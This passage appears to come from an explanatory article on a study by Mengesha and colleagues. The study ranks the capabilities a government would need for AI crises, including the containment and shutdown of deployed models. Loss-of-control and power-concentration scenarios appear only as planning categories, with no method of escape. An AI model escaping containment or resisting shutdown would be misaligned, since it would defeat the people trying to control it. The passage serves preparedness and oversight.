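In the paper's ranking, published in August 2026, mobilising institutions and joint international action came at or near the top under almost every rule. But when only decisive capabilities counted, mobilising institutions qualified in 4% of scenarios, and containing a deployed model led with 32%. A government could therefore start coordinating before it decides how much risk to accept, but it would still need a way to contain a deployed model in the worst cases.

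The study also ranks the threats by how far demand for capabilities exceeds what a government could improvise. The gap was 62% for loss of control, 57% for concentration of power, 38% for biological threats and 36% for cyberattacks. Existing health and cybersecurity agencies cover part of the last two. Some loss-of-control scenarios required 12 of the 13 rated capabilities at once. If a government had an independent 90% chance of having each one ready, it would have only a 28% chance of having all 12 ready (0.9¹²).

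These figures only illustrate the method. The team rated 13 of its 65 capabilities, with at most two ratings for each, and used its own judgement instead of a panel of experts. The mix of scenarios also affects the ranking. In an earlier American exercise, 12 of 15 scenarios involved terrorism, so the planners' list suited terrorism best. The method doesn't cover when to invest in each capability, so a government would have to decide that with triggers like those in the previous section.

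Mengesha and colleagues suggest two inexpensive first steps: naming a lead institution for each class of crisis, and checking the existing contacts between governments, developers and suppliers. A government could quickly test both by sending a mock warning in the middle of the night and measuring how long it takes to reach someone who can switch off the affected system.
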